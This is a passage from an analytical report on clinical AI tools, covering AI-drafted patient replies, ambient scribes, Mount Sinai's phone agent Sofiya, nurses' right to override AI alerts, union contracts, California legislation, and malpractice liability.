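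### Drafted replies to patients

When a patient writes through a hospital's online portal, a language model can draft a reply using the message and parts of the patient's record. The clinician edits and sends the draft, or ignores it and writes her own. She may need to open the record to find an error, which removes much of the convenience of having a draft.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch such errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 failed to correct each one, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed they were safe to use.

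The experiment was small, and all the physicians saw AI drafts, so it can't show how many errors they would have made writing their own replies. It also measured only whether they changed the text, and some may have noticed a problem but thought it too minor to fix. Still, hospitals rely on clinicians to catch errors by reading drafts before they go out, and in this experiment that safeguard failed more often than it worked.

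*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots with real patients almost always had to edit the AI-written drafts they used. Frequent editing is weak evidence of careful checking, because a doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone without correcting a wrong dose.

Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The 75 health professionals in New York followed in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used 19.4% of drafts. The software also drafted replies to messages that needed none, and 80% of messages never got a reply. Using a draft saves about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A clinician who gets 100 drafts and uses 20 would therefore save under seven minutes, and would lose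 all of that time if she spent five seconds looking at each of the other 80.

Dartmouth researchers also found fault with AI drafts in 2026, after analysing 146,000 portal conversations. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included inaccurate details, according to Shryock in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. The researchers measured how closely the drafts matched what physicians would write. They did not time the editing, so the extra editing work is an inference.

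### Does the time saved survive careful checking?

Two randomised trials from 2025 found that AI scribes modestly reduced the time clinicians spent on notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or no scribe. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those without a scribe, while DAX made no clear difference. Doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the saving per scribed note may have been larger. In the other trial, with 66 clinicians, access to a scribe saved about 22 minutes a day on notes, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

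A study published in JAMA in April 2026 was much larger but not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians, of whom 1,809 adopted AI scribes. Adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. After-hours work in the record did not change significantly, and the study did not assess the quality of the notes, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026).

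These savings should already account for the checking that clinicians did, because time spent in a note normally includes reading and correcting the draft, but not for checking they skipped. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study of past records, scribes saved 73 seconds per patient, or about 24 minutes over a shift of 20 patients. Another 73 seconds of checking per note would cancel that saving. Doctors in the study spent an average of 173 seconds on all their documentation for a scribed visit, whereas clinicians in the simulations described in *For the record* needed an average of four and a half minutes just to edit a draft. The notes and settings differed, but the gap suggests that some of the saving may come from light checking.

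A clinician who replayed a 15-minute recording to check every note would save no time. She could keep some of the benefit by concentrating on the riskiest parts. Fox and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in allergies, medications and, after telephone calls, records of examinations that never took place. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that scribes most often left out the patient's social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms the patient had reported. Before opening the draft, a clinician could jot down two or three things the note must contain, then compare the draft with that list.

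### Who gets relief and who does the correcting

Clinicians often report more relief than the minutes saved would explain. In the 66-clinician trial, exhaustion and detachment from others fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. In another study, of 186 clinicians, burnout fell by 13.9 percentage points, according to a commentary quoted by the AMA. A researcher on the JAMA study said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the time savings were unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout. Doctors may find it less tiring to look at a patient than to type while listening. Clinicians also know whether they have a scribe, so some of the improvement may come from being glad to have one.

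Some doctors still have to correct much of what AI scribes write. An emergency physician surveyed for *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians* wrote that, for most patients, the AI scribe DAX "generates a lousy history that then takes a lot of time to edit". Few of this doctor's patients could give a clear history, so the software had little usable information. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who used scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the documentation.

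Nurses' complaints are partly about having to correct AI-written text they did not ask for. Wells and Park describe a composite nurse, Susan, who tries to make sense of AI-written summaries and orders for a patient, looks for errors and suggests corrections. A scribe gives a doctor a draft of something she would otherwise have to write, but Susan's corrections add to her work even if the AI saves time for someone else.

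Some hospitals now offer nurses ambient charting tools like those doctors use. Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach (not New York's Mount Sinai) is giving nurses Epic's version. Its chief nursing officer says the tool lets them "step out from behind the keyboard". The hospital was encouraged that its physicians spent nearly 30% less time in the chart per visit. Nurses record many more separate measurements than doctors do, so the hospital should time their charting too.

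### Sofiya's phone calls at Mount Sinai

Sofiya is an AI agent that phones patients the day before a heart procedure at Mount Sinai in New York. Nurses used to make these calls. Sofiya tells patients when to arrive and when to stop eating, asks about allergies and medications, and answers questions. It refers requests for medication advice to a nurse. After each call, it writes a summary, which a nurse checks before it enters the health record.

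*Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* (Kini, Vengrenyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcomes of the 806 calls the virtual agent, Sofiya, made in its first 90 days, in early 2025.

| Result | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No callback needed after a nurse's review | 295 | 37% |
| Nurse made a short clarifying call | 303 | 38% |
| Converted to a human call | 98 | 12% |
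| Incomplete | 110 | 14% |

Annapoorna Kini, who directs the unit, told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified to the New York City Council in November 2025 that nurses must still check Sofiya's work for accuracy. The hospital's later published results are consistent with both claims. *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls*, an account of those results, reports that a nurse reviewed every call and that preparing a patient took 8.9 minutes on average with Sofiya, compared with an estimated 20 minutes before. It puts the yearly saving at 37.3 twelve-hour shifts, or about 448 hours, which is close to the rate Kini described.

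The reported saving of 200 hours depends on the hospital's estimate that the old calls took 20 minutes. If they took 15, Sofiya would save 6.1 minutes per patient instead of 11.1, or about 110 hours in total. Three people also reviewed each of the first 800 or so calls, Kini told Becker's Hospital Review in *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai's latest AI assistant*. If each spent five minutes per call, they used about 200 hours, as much as Sofiya reportedly saved in five months. That is a reasonable amount of one-time work to introduce a tool safely, but a hospital copying Mount Sinai should plan for it.

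The nurses' review also found six wrong or unsupported answers that led to incomplete calls in the first 90 days, including a wrong callback number and incorrect information about an overnight stay. Nurses corrected them. In the next 90 days, no wrong answers led to incomplete calls, but that count would leave out any wrong answer in a call that Sofiya completed.

### What a signature can guarantee when volume rises

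A signature shows who accepted a text and will have to answer for it, but not how carefully that person read it. The record system's data don't reliably show this either. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the drafts with available data completely unedited, which could mean that they signed without reading. But the physicians who rated drafts had no concerns about 68% of the ones they rated, so many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes.

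Careful reading gets harder as the number of drafts grows. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day, one of which has a serious error, and she catches 80% of these errors. Over a five-day week she misses one and signs the note anyway. If the hospital then books 30 patients a day without giving her more time to review, and her catch rate falls to 70%, she will miss more than two a week. Her missed errors will have more than doubled after a 50% increase in notes.

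Staff would have less to read if they checked only the outputs that software marks as doubtful. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial with 2,164 outpatients in which nurses stepped in when an audio chatbot's software detected uncertainty. The software failed to flag 6 of the 40 answers that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful, so a nurse who reviewed only flagged answers would not see those six. Mount Sinai's rule that a nurse reviews every call takes more time but avoids this problem.

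The UC Davis and *One note in three* figures come from drafts, so they do not show how many errors remain after a clinician signs. A hospital could find out by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings each month, if it keeps the recordings long enough. The reviewer would need to listen to the recording before reading the note, because someone who read the note first could easily miss what it left out.

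## Overriding an AI recommendation

Hospitals usually say that their clinicians have the final word over any AI tool, but a nurse may be unable to override a recommendation during a shift, perhaps with a charge nurse waiting for her to start the protocol. To do so, she needs time to examine the patient, and either the authority to withhold the recommended step or quick access to someone who has it. She also needs a place to record her reasons and some assurance that the hospital won't punish a reasonable decision.

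### The penalty for being wrong

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis, drew a patient's blood after a sepsis alert she doubted. She feared discipline if she refused and turned out to be wrong. The hospital said nurses do not face discipline for overriding an algorithm "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

That is a reasonable policy, since no hospital can promise to overlook every mistake. But the nurse has to guess in advance how a manager will judge her decision, and even a careful nurse will sometimes be wrong. Suppose she overrides a sepsis alert only when the patient's chance of sepsis is 2%. After 50 such overrides, the chance that at least one of those patients had sepsis is:

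1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

If a nurse overrides an alert and the patient is then harmed, the record will show that she did not act on it, and a decision that was sensible at the time may later look like an obvious mistake. Following a wrong alert has much milder consequences for her, because the patient gets the needle, the infection risk and the bill. How the hospital responds to the harm will probably affect her next decision more than its written policy does.

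UC Davis's advice to contact the physician works only if the physician answers quickly. Adam Hart got help only because a physician happened to overhear his argument with the charge nurse. A hospital could make the right to override easier to use by naming the person who settles such disagreements on each shift and setting a time limit for a reply.

Nurses who seldom override may also lose the habit of questioning a tool. Jeff Breslin, a nurse in Lansing, Michigan, who has trained nurses for years, said newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Breslin is also a vice president of National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against many of the ways hospitals use AI. Other clinicians warned that colleagues who are penalised for overriding an algorithm will rely on it more.

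### What nurses report

NNU, the largest American union of registered nurses, has covered overriding in two surveys. In the earlier one, 24% of 1,042 nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. Those who said they could not override it made up about 7% of everyone surveyed.

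The second survey ran from January 18 to March 4, 2024, and had more than 2,300 respondents. Firth reports in *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* that 40% of nurses in facilities with software that predicts patients' outcomes, risks or discharge needs said they could not change its scores to reflect their own judgment. In facilities with devices that use images and sound to assess patients, 29% said they could not change results such as pain scores.

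Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* describes the 29% as nurses who could not override the AI, but a nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to act against it. Hospitals need the original score to check the model's accuracy later, but the nurse should be able to record her own assessment beside it. If she can't, a wrong pain score could mislead the next nurse or the doctor who prescribes the painkillers.

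The respondents were registered nurses and NNU members, and neither article explains how the union found them. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, describes NNU as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces. Nurses with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer its survey. The results, now more than two years old, are good evidence that some nurses face these restrictions, but not of how many American nurses do.

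Black Book Research's August 2026 survey is more recent but much smaller. TechTarget reports that 38% of the 202 nurses surveyed said they felt safe overriding AI, but does not report how the firm recruited them. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Some of the other 62% may have been unsure or never needed to override AI, rather than feeling unsafe doing so.

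Other answers in the same survey suggest why a nurse might hesitate to override a recommendation. Among respondents, 57% said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context. If complying takes one click but overriding requires a written explanation and a conversation with a manager, a busy nurse has a reason to comply even when nobody threatens her with discipline.

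### What unions have won in contracts

Some nurses have sought more control by bargaining over which tools reach the ward. The strongest clause appears to be in the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, which National Nurses United says prevents the hospital from using AI without the union's approval. The hospital did not respond when Healthcare Brew asked for comment. In New York, nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Kane, executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, called this a first for nurses' union contracts in the state.

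AI was also an issue in the strike that began on January 12, 2026, at three large New York City systems, Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. About 10,500 nurses at the first two ratified new contracts on February 11, according to Fortune (2026). NewYork-Presbyterian's nurses rejected a similar proposal and stayed out until they ratified their own deal, 41 days after the strike began. WABC's *Last of NYC's striking nurses to head back to work* (2026) called theirs the first contract to include protections against AI, but the contracts at Mission and South Shore, and those the other strikers had just ratified, already included such protections.

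The public descriptions don't make clear what the New York clauses require. NYSNA announced that the Montefiore and Mount Sinai nurses had won safeguards against AI "in their contracts for the first time", but did not quote any. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) described them as protections against nurses losing their jobs to AI. Such a clause could be important to a nurse whose hospital wants to replace her with a chatbot, but it would not help her refuse to give fluids after a sepsis alert.

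The *Summary of Contract Changes* from OSUNO, a nurses' union in Ohio, quotes part of a clause that commits the employer to ensuring that clinical technology and AI will "complement, not diminish or replace" nurses' skill, judgment and decision-making. This comes closer to protecting overrides. A nurse could cite it in a grievance if the hospital disciplined her for rejecting an alert, though someone would have to decide whether requiring her to respond to an alert "diminishes" her judgment. Penn State's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders* keeps a collection of contract language for other unions to borrow.

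Nurses at Munson Medical Center in Traverse City, Michigan, ratified a three-year contract in June 2026 that covers the hospital's use of AI. According to Interlochen Public Radio's *Munson nurses ratify new 3-year deal, after months without a contract* (2026), the union says the contract defines AI and protects nurses' voices in patient care. Munson must notify the union about new AI technology and give nurses a chance to meet and discuss it. Megan Slater, a nurse on the bargaining team, said the contract does not let nurses "absolutely flat out deny" any AI. They can ask for proper education about a tool and question whether it is appropriate. Munson's spokesperson said the aim was to give nurses a "seat at the table" and a forum for their concerns.

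Munson's nurses were bargaining before the hospital had bought AI note-taking software or diagnostic tools for nursing, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). James Walker, a member of the bargaining committee, worried that software might take in a reading from a badly placed blood pressure cuff before anyone had checked it. Meeting before the hospital buys a tool is a good time to settle how nurses can correct such a reading and who decides when a nurse's judgment differs from the tool's output. But the hospital's managers may come to that meeting without answers, as UC Davis's managers did over the BioButton.

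### California's AB 1979

In 2026, California's legislature considered two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association. AB 1979 would protect clinicians' ability to use their own judgment, and AB 2575 would limit what employers could do to them for using it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30 and vetoed AB 2575.

California's AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), it requires health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed providers' ability to exercise independent professional judgment, within their scope of practice, when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The law defines such a system as AI that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation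 or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It also prohibits these organisations from using AI to independently perform clinical work that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it.

The hospital's duty became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature.

| Version | Duty on the hospital |
|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | Not to use AI to "replace the use of professional judgment" |
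| Late April | To ensure that no clinical decision is "based solely on" a system's output, and that a professional "exercises" independent judgment |
| July | To take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a professional "retains the ability to exercise" independent judgment |

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) records that hospitals and physicians objected to the bill's first version as "vague and open to interpretation" and said it would amount to a ban on AI in health care. The California Medical Association said it would rule out tools that summarise records or predict deterioration, even under a physician's direct supervision. The objectors had a point, because the bill listed assessing patients among the duties in which AI could not replace judgment, and a risk score arguably does part of that assessment.

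Opponents still complained in the summer that the bill did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) of the July version listed Epic as an opponent and Kaiser Permanente as opposed unless the bill changed. The California Hospital Association's page *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) shows that the association ended up neutral.

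The April wording, "exercises", would have required a hospital to ensure that someone actually thought about the output, whereas the final law's "retains the ability to exercise" requires it to take reasonable steps to ensure that someone could. Assembly Member Mia Bonta, the bill's author, cited the 2023 experiment with a deliberately biased model. The clinicians in that experiment were free to reject the model's predictions, so preserving that freedom would not have prevented their errors.

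The law may still help a nurse in Beebe's position. A hospital that required her to follow every sepsis protocol, and gave her no quick way to reach a physician, would have trouble showing that she could exercise independent judgment. But a hospital with a written policy like UC Davis's could argue that it had taken reasonable steps, even if nurses were afraid to use the policy. Enforcement may also be limited. State medical boards have jurisdiction over violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Neither power gives a nurse a remedy if her employer disciplines her for an override.

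### AB 2575 and the veto

AB 2575 would have created that remedy. The April 23 version, reproduced in the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), would have barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against a worker providing direct patient care solely because she overrode a system's output or relied on it. Workers could have taken complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill would also have prevented developers and hospitals from arguing that a clinician's failure to override broke the chain of responsibility for harm.

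Hospitals would also have had to give staff a written notice about each system, covering its intended patients, inputs, known risks, training data and testing, and when staff could override it. The notice would have been due at least 90 days before a new system went live or an existing one changed materially. It would have replaced much of the information that federal rules will stop requiring in December, and delivered it to the people who answer the alerts. Another new California law, SB 503, requires developers to give hospitals similar documentation.

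In supporting the bill, the California Nurses Association argued that a formal right to override AI is not enough, because productivity monitoring and staffing software pressure workers to follow outputs they disagree with (*A.B. 2575*, 2026). It added that workers who don't follow them may fear discipline, performance penalties or heavier workloads. The Black Book survey gives this some support, though it does not show how often employers punish overrides.

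The main objection was that the bill would protect bad decisions along with good ones. According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an early version covered workers who overrode a recommendation, or asked to, if they judged the override appropriate. In April, a committee of the Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, heard the concern that this language might shield employees from any professional accountability and place it all on the employer. The legislature then added the word "solely" and made clear that workers still had to meet the standard of care. The notice would now tell workers that they could override when necessary to meet that standard or comply with the law.

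These changes did not satisfy the hospitals. In August, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter from a coalition that included physicians and health plans, claimed that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override without review. The coalition said hospitals would become liable for addressing a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. It also objected that the notice requirements treated every tool as a modern AI model, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on hospitals with the least money.

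The claim about unrestrained authority is hard to reconcile with the April text, which left the standard of care in place. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient, because not looking would have been a reason separate from the override. The harder case is a nurse who examines the patient, misjudges the signs and withholds treatment from someone with sepsis, because the override is itself the error. If the hospital said it was disciplining her for poor care, she would say the real reason was the override.

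Overrides can harm patients. If 12% of alerts are right, as in the 2021 Michigan test, a nurse who dismisses 100 of them unread will be correct 88 times and leave 12 patients with sepsis without the check the alert called for. Hospitals can reduce this danger by requiring someone to examine every flagged patient, while protecting nurses who do so and then decide against giving fluids. This would preserve most of the alert's benefit, though it would not reduce the time nurses spend on false alarms.

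According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought the "solely based on" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

Both reasons for the veto are fair. Suppose a nurse overrides an alert, writes her note an hour late and receives a warning. If the hospital can show that the late note contributed to the warning, the warning was not based solely on the override, and she loses. If the override was the only issue, the commissioner would have to decide whether withholding treatment was good care. The legislature had added "solely" to address the concern about shielding poor care, but the word became a reason for the veto. A new bill could use a less demanding test of the employer's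 motive and have independent clinicians assess the care first.

Newsom did sign SB 947, which covers employers generally and takes effect on July 1, 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or firing someone based on software output alone. A person must support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. This should help a nurse whose hospital uses software to score her performance, perhaps partly on how often she overrides alerts, but it would not stop a manager who read the chart and disagreed with her from disciplining her.

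### The bills in Congress and Illinois

The *Right to Override Act*, a federal proposal from 2025, would go further than either California bill. It would require employers to let health professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient, and to train them in when and how to do so. Each employer would also need an AI committee that includes any union, has at least as many non-managers as managers, and meets at least quarterly.

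The bill defines punishment to include dismissal, discipline, a worse schedule, a lost promotion or a poor performance review. It uses the same burden of proof as a federal law that protects airline whistleblowers. In a complaint to the Department of Labor, the nurse with the late note would only have to show that her override contributed to the warning. Her employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have given the warning anyway. A worker could also sue, and a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation in addition to lost pay.

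These terms would make the right much easier to use, but they would also strengthen the objection about poor care. The federal bill would let professionals override a tool when, in their own judgment, doing so suits the patient, whereas California's amended bill referred to the standard of care. The federal bill covers tools based on clinical guidelines as well as those that learn from data, so it could protect a nurse like Hart even if a fixed rule had set off the alert. The text on Senator Edward Markey's website is a draft with blanks for the bill number and committee, and employers have no duty to follow it.

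Illinois HB 4804 would allow AI as clinical decision support only under a registered nurse's control (Illinois General Assembly, *Registered Nurse Use of AI*, 2026). Employers would have to train nurses in a tool's known failures and give them access to the data and key factors behind any recommendation they use in direct care. Employers could not rely solely on AI for staffing, triage, admission, discharge or transfer decisions.

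But the bill would also allow a nurse to be disciplined for violating the AI rules, which could add to her fear of blame. Representative Bob Morgan filed it on February 2, 2026, and four days later the House sent it to the Rules Committee, where it remained as of mid-February.

### What override records reveal

A hospital needs a record of overrides to learn where a tool fails. If nurses on a cancer ward often reject sepsis alerts because leukemia explains the abnormal blood results, the hospital can raise the alert threshold on that ward or warn staff about those patients. The nurse's reason is as useful as the override, because "patient already on antibiotics" and "sensor fell off" require different fixes.

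The same record can make a careful nurse look careless. Consider two nurses who each receive 50 sepsis alerts, with invented results:

| | Cancer ward nurse | Emergency nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 50 | 50 |
| Alerts for patients with sepsis | 4 | 15 |
| Overrides | 45 | 25 |
| Overrides for patients with sepsis | 1 | 3 |

The cancer nurse overrode 90% of her alerts and the emergency nurse 50%. Of these overrides, 44 of the cancer nurse's 45 (98%) were correct, compared with 22 of the emergency nurse's 25 (88%). A manager who saw only the override rates might send the cancer nurse for retraining. The cancer nurse wrongly dismissed one of four true alerts and the emergency nurse three of 15, but these numbers are too small to show which of them has better judgment. The clearest difference is in the tool's accuracy, since its alerts were right 8% of the time on the cancer ward and 30% of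 the time in the emergency department.

Someone also has to establish which patients had sepsis. If developers retrained the model with every override labeled a false alarm, it would give lower scores to patients like the four these nurses missed.

Nurses have some reason to expect managers to check their individual records. In the Black Book survey, 71% said AI systems could trace activities to a particular nurse, and 51% said their hospital used data from AI in performance reviews or coaching. About half said they had changed the timing of their documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags, and a third were less willing to report a near miss. A nurse who fears the record may mark an alert as accepted and then do something else. The hospital would count this as agreement and would not learn about the fault in the tool.

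The federal bill is meant to separate the two uses. It would prohibit employers from sharing override data about a named clinician, or about a group so small that its members could be identified, but would still let them review how well the tool performs. Employers would also have to review patterns of faulty outputs that staff frequently override. The ban has exceptions for telling a patient about a decision in her care and for legal cases involving malpractice, negligence or other violations of law, so a nurse's record could still be used in court. The bill does not define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a manager could read the record inside the hospital.

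If a hospital banned all access to the names of staff who override alerts, it could not identify a nurse who dismissed every alert unread. One compromise is to give the people who maintain the tool the reasons for overrides without the names, and to let separate clinical reviewers open the named record when a patient may have been harmed. Those reviewers should then see what the nurse knew at the time, including how often that alert had been wrong on her ward.

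## Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

If an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury in the United States, the patient can sue the clinician, the hospital or the company that developed the tool. Clinicians and hospitals bear most of the liability, because courts have been reluctant to hold software companies liable for clinicians' decisions. Courts have issued few rulings on AI so far, so lawyers rely on older malpractice law, and researchers have used mock jurors to see how a trial might go.

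### The four parts of a negligence claim

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage. She must show that each is more likely than not.

Clinicians owe a legal duty to the patients they treat. They breach it if they fall below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would do in the circumstances. Each side usually calls expert witnesses to tell the jury what such a clinician would have done. If a doctor dismissed a sepsis alert, the experts would argue about whether a competent doctor would have examined the patient first. Showing that the alert was right would not be enough to prove a breach.

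Causation is often harder to prove. After two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER's sepsis alerts, deaths among sepsis patients fell by about 17%. Even if the alerts caused the whole fall, about five in six of the patients who died without the alerts would have died with them too. A family whose relative died after staff ignored an alert could not win on that figure alone. They would need evidence about the patient, for example that she was young and still hours away from shock when the alert appeared. Some states allow a claim for a lost chance of survival, which is easier to prove.

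A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, including most nurses. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a patient may still be able to sue the hospital if it presented the doctor as its own. The hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, such as choosing a tool carelessly, but it is unclear how far this liability extends to AI.

The closest precedents concern medical devices. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital automatically liable for a defective device that a surgeon had chosen. The court left open whether hospitals must investigate the devices they use, but thought such a duty would be unwise if it were expensive and only duplicated the FDA's work. That reasoning is weaker for AI because many tools never go through FDA review. Accuracy can also vary between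 hospitals, as it did for Epic's sepsis model, so a hospital's own test can reveal problems that a national review would miss.

A patient can sue a developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. A product claim requires proof of a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings, but not proof that the company was careless. Most American courts have hesitated to treat health care software as a product, because it gives recommendations and a clinician decides what to do. If a developer avoids FDA review because clinicians can check its software's recommendations, it can also use that check to argue that the software is not to blame.

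FDA approval can also protect a developer, but seldom does. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that the agency's strictest form of approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Very few AI tools have received that approval. For most of the tools the FDA has reviewed, developers only had to show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, and the Court ruled in 1996 that this kind of review does not block such claims.

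### Following or rejecting the advice

In 2019, the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out when a doctor who uses AI would be liable. They varied whether the AI recommended standard or unusual treatment, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. The table below adapts their eight scenarios and adds the hospital and the developer.

| AI recommends | Doctor | Treatment given | Patient | Who is exposed |
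|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, rightly | Follows | Standard | Does well | Nobody |
| Standard treatment, rightly | Rejects | Unusual | Is harmed | Doctor, and hospital if it employs her |
| Standard treatment, wrongly | Follows | Standard | Is harmed | Probably nobody |
| Standard treatment, wrongly | Rejects | Unusual | Does well | Nobody |
| Unusual treatment, rightly | Follows | Unusual | Does well | Nobody |
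| Unusual treatment, rightly | Rejects | Standard | Is harmed | Probably nobody |
| Unusual treatment, wrongly | Follows | Unusual | Is harmed | Doctor, hospital if it employs her, perhaps developer |
| Unusual treatment, wrongly | Rejects | Standard | Does well | Nobody |

A doctor risks liability only when she gives an unusual treatment and the patient is harmed, whatever the AI advised. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price, Gerke and Cohen therefore concluded that medical AI is safest to use as "a confirmatory tool". They worried that this would waste much of its value.

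Suppose a tool recommends an unusual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 95 of them. A doctor who follows it every time harms five patients, each of whom has good grounds to sue her. If she gives all 100 the standard treatment, 95 do worse than they could have but would find it hard to sue.

Sepsis alerts usually fit the top half of the table, because they lead to a protocol that most doctors consider standard treatment. A doctor who follows the protocol is fairly safe from liability but risks it by wrongly overriding the protocol. But the standard of care depends on the patient, and an expert could argue that a large dose of fluid was the unusual choice for Adam Hart's dialysis patient.

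### If AI becomes part of standard care

Two of the eight results could change if competent doctors come to rely on a tool. A doctor who rejected its correct advice to use an unusual treatment could become liable for the harm. One who followed its wrong advice could gain some protection, because other competent doctors would have done the same. The second change will probably come sooner, because American courts often protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. Doctors who keep to older methods should therefore be safe from liability for some time.

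Doctors could also become liable for not using AI. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told MDedge that if software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, became part of the standard of care, a radiologist who missed a clot without it could be at legal risk. He said medicine had not reached that stage. The 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups described by Medical Economics (2025) mostly agreed that AI was not yet part of the standard of care, though many expected it to be.

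Even then, the standard of care would probably not require clinicians to follow every AI recommendation. No competent doctor would give thalidomide to a pregnant woman with mild nausea because software recommended it. For sepsis alerts, the standard might require clinicians to examine the patient promptly rather than to start treatment.

### What mock jurors decided

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors would judge doctors as the legal analysis predicts. In March 2020, the researchers gave American adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor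 could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. The German groups are a useful comparison because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of a jury. Higher ratings mean that participants considered the doctor more reasonable.

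| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose against advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

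(The 2026 paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, but its other figures fit 6.07.)

The fairest way to see the effect of the AI's advice is to compare doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, participants scored a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whether it was the standard dose or the unusual one. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised her score by only 0.68 points. On the legal analysis, the standard dose should have protected her whatever the AI recommended, but these participants cared more about whether she had agreed with it.

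The effect was smaller in 2023. American adults rated doctors 0.42 points higher for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the later study also worded its question differently. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the 2023 participants did not clearly prefer a doctor who followed it to one who refused.

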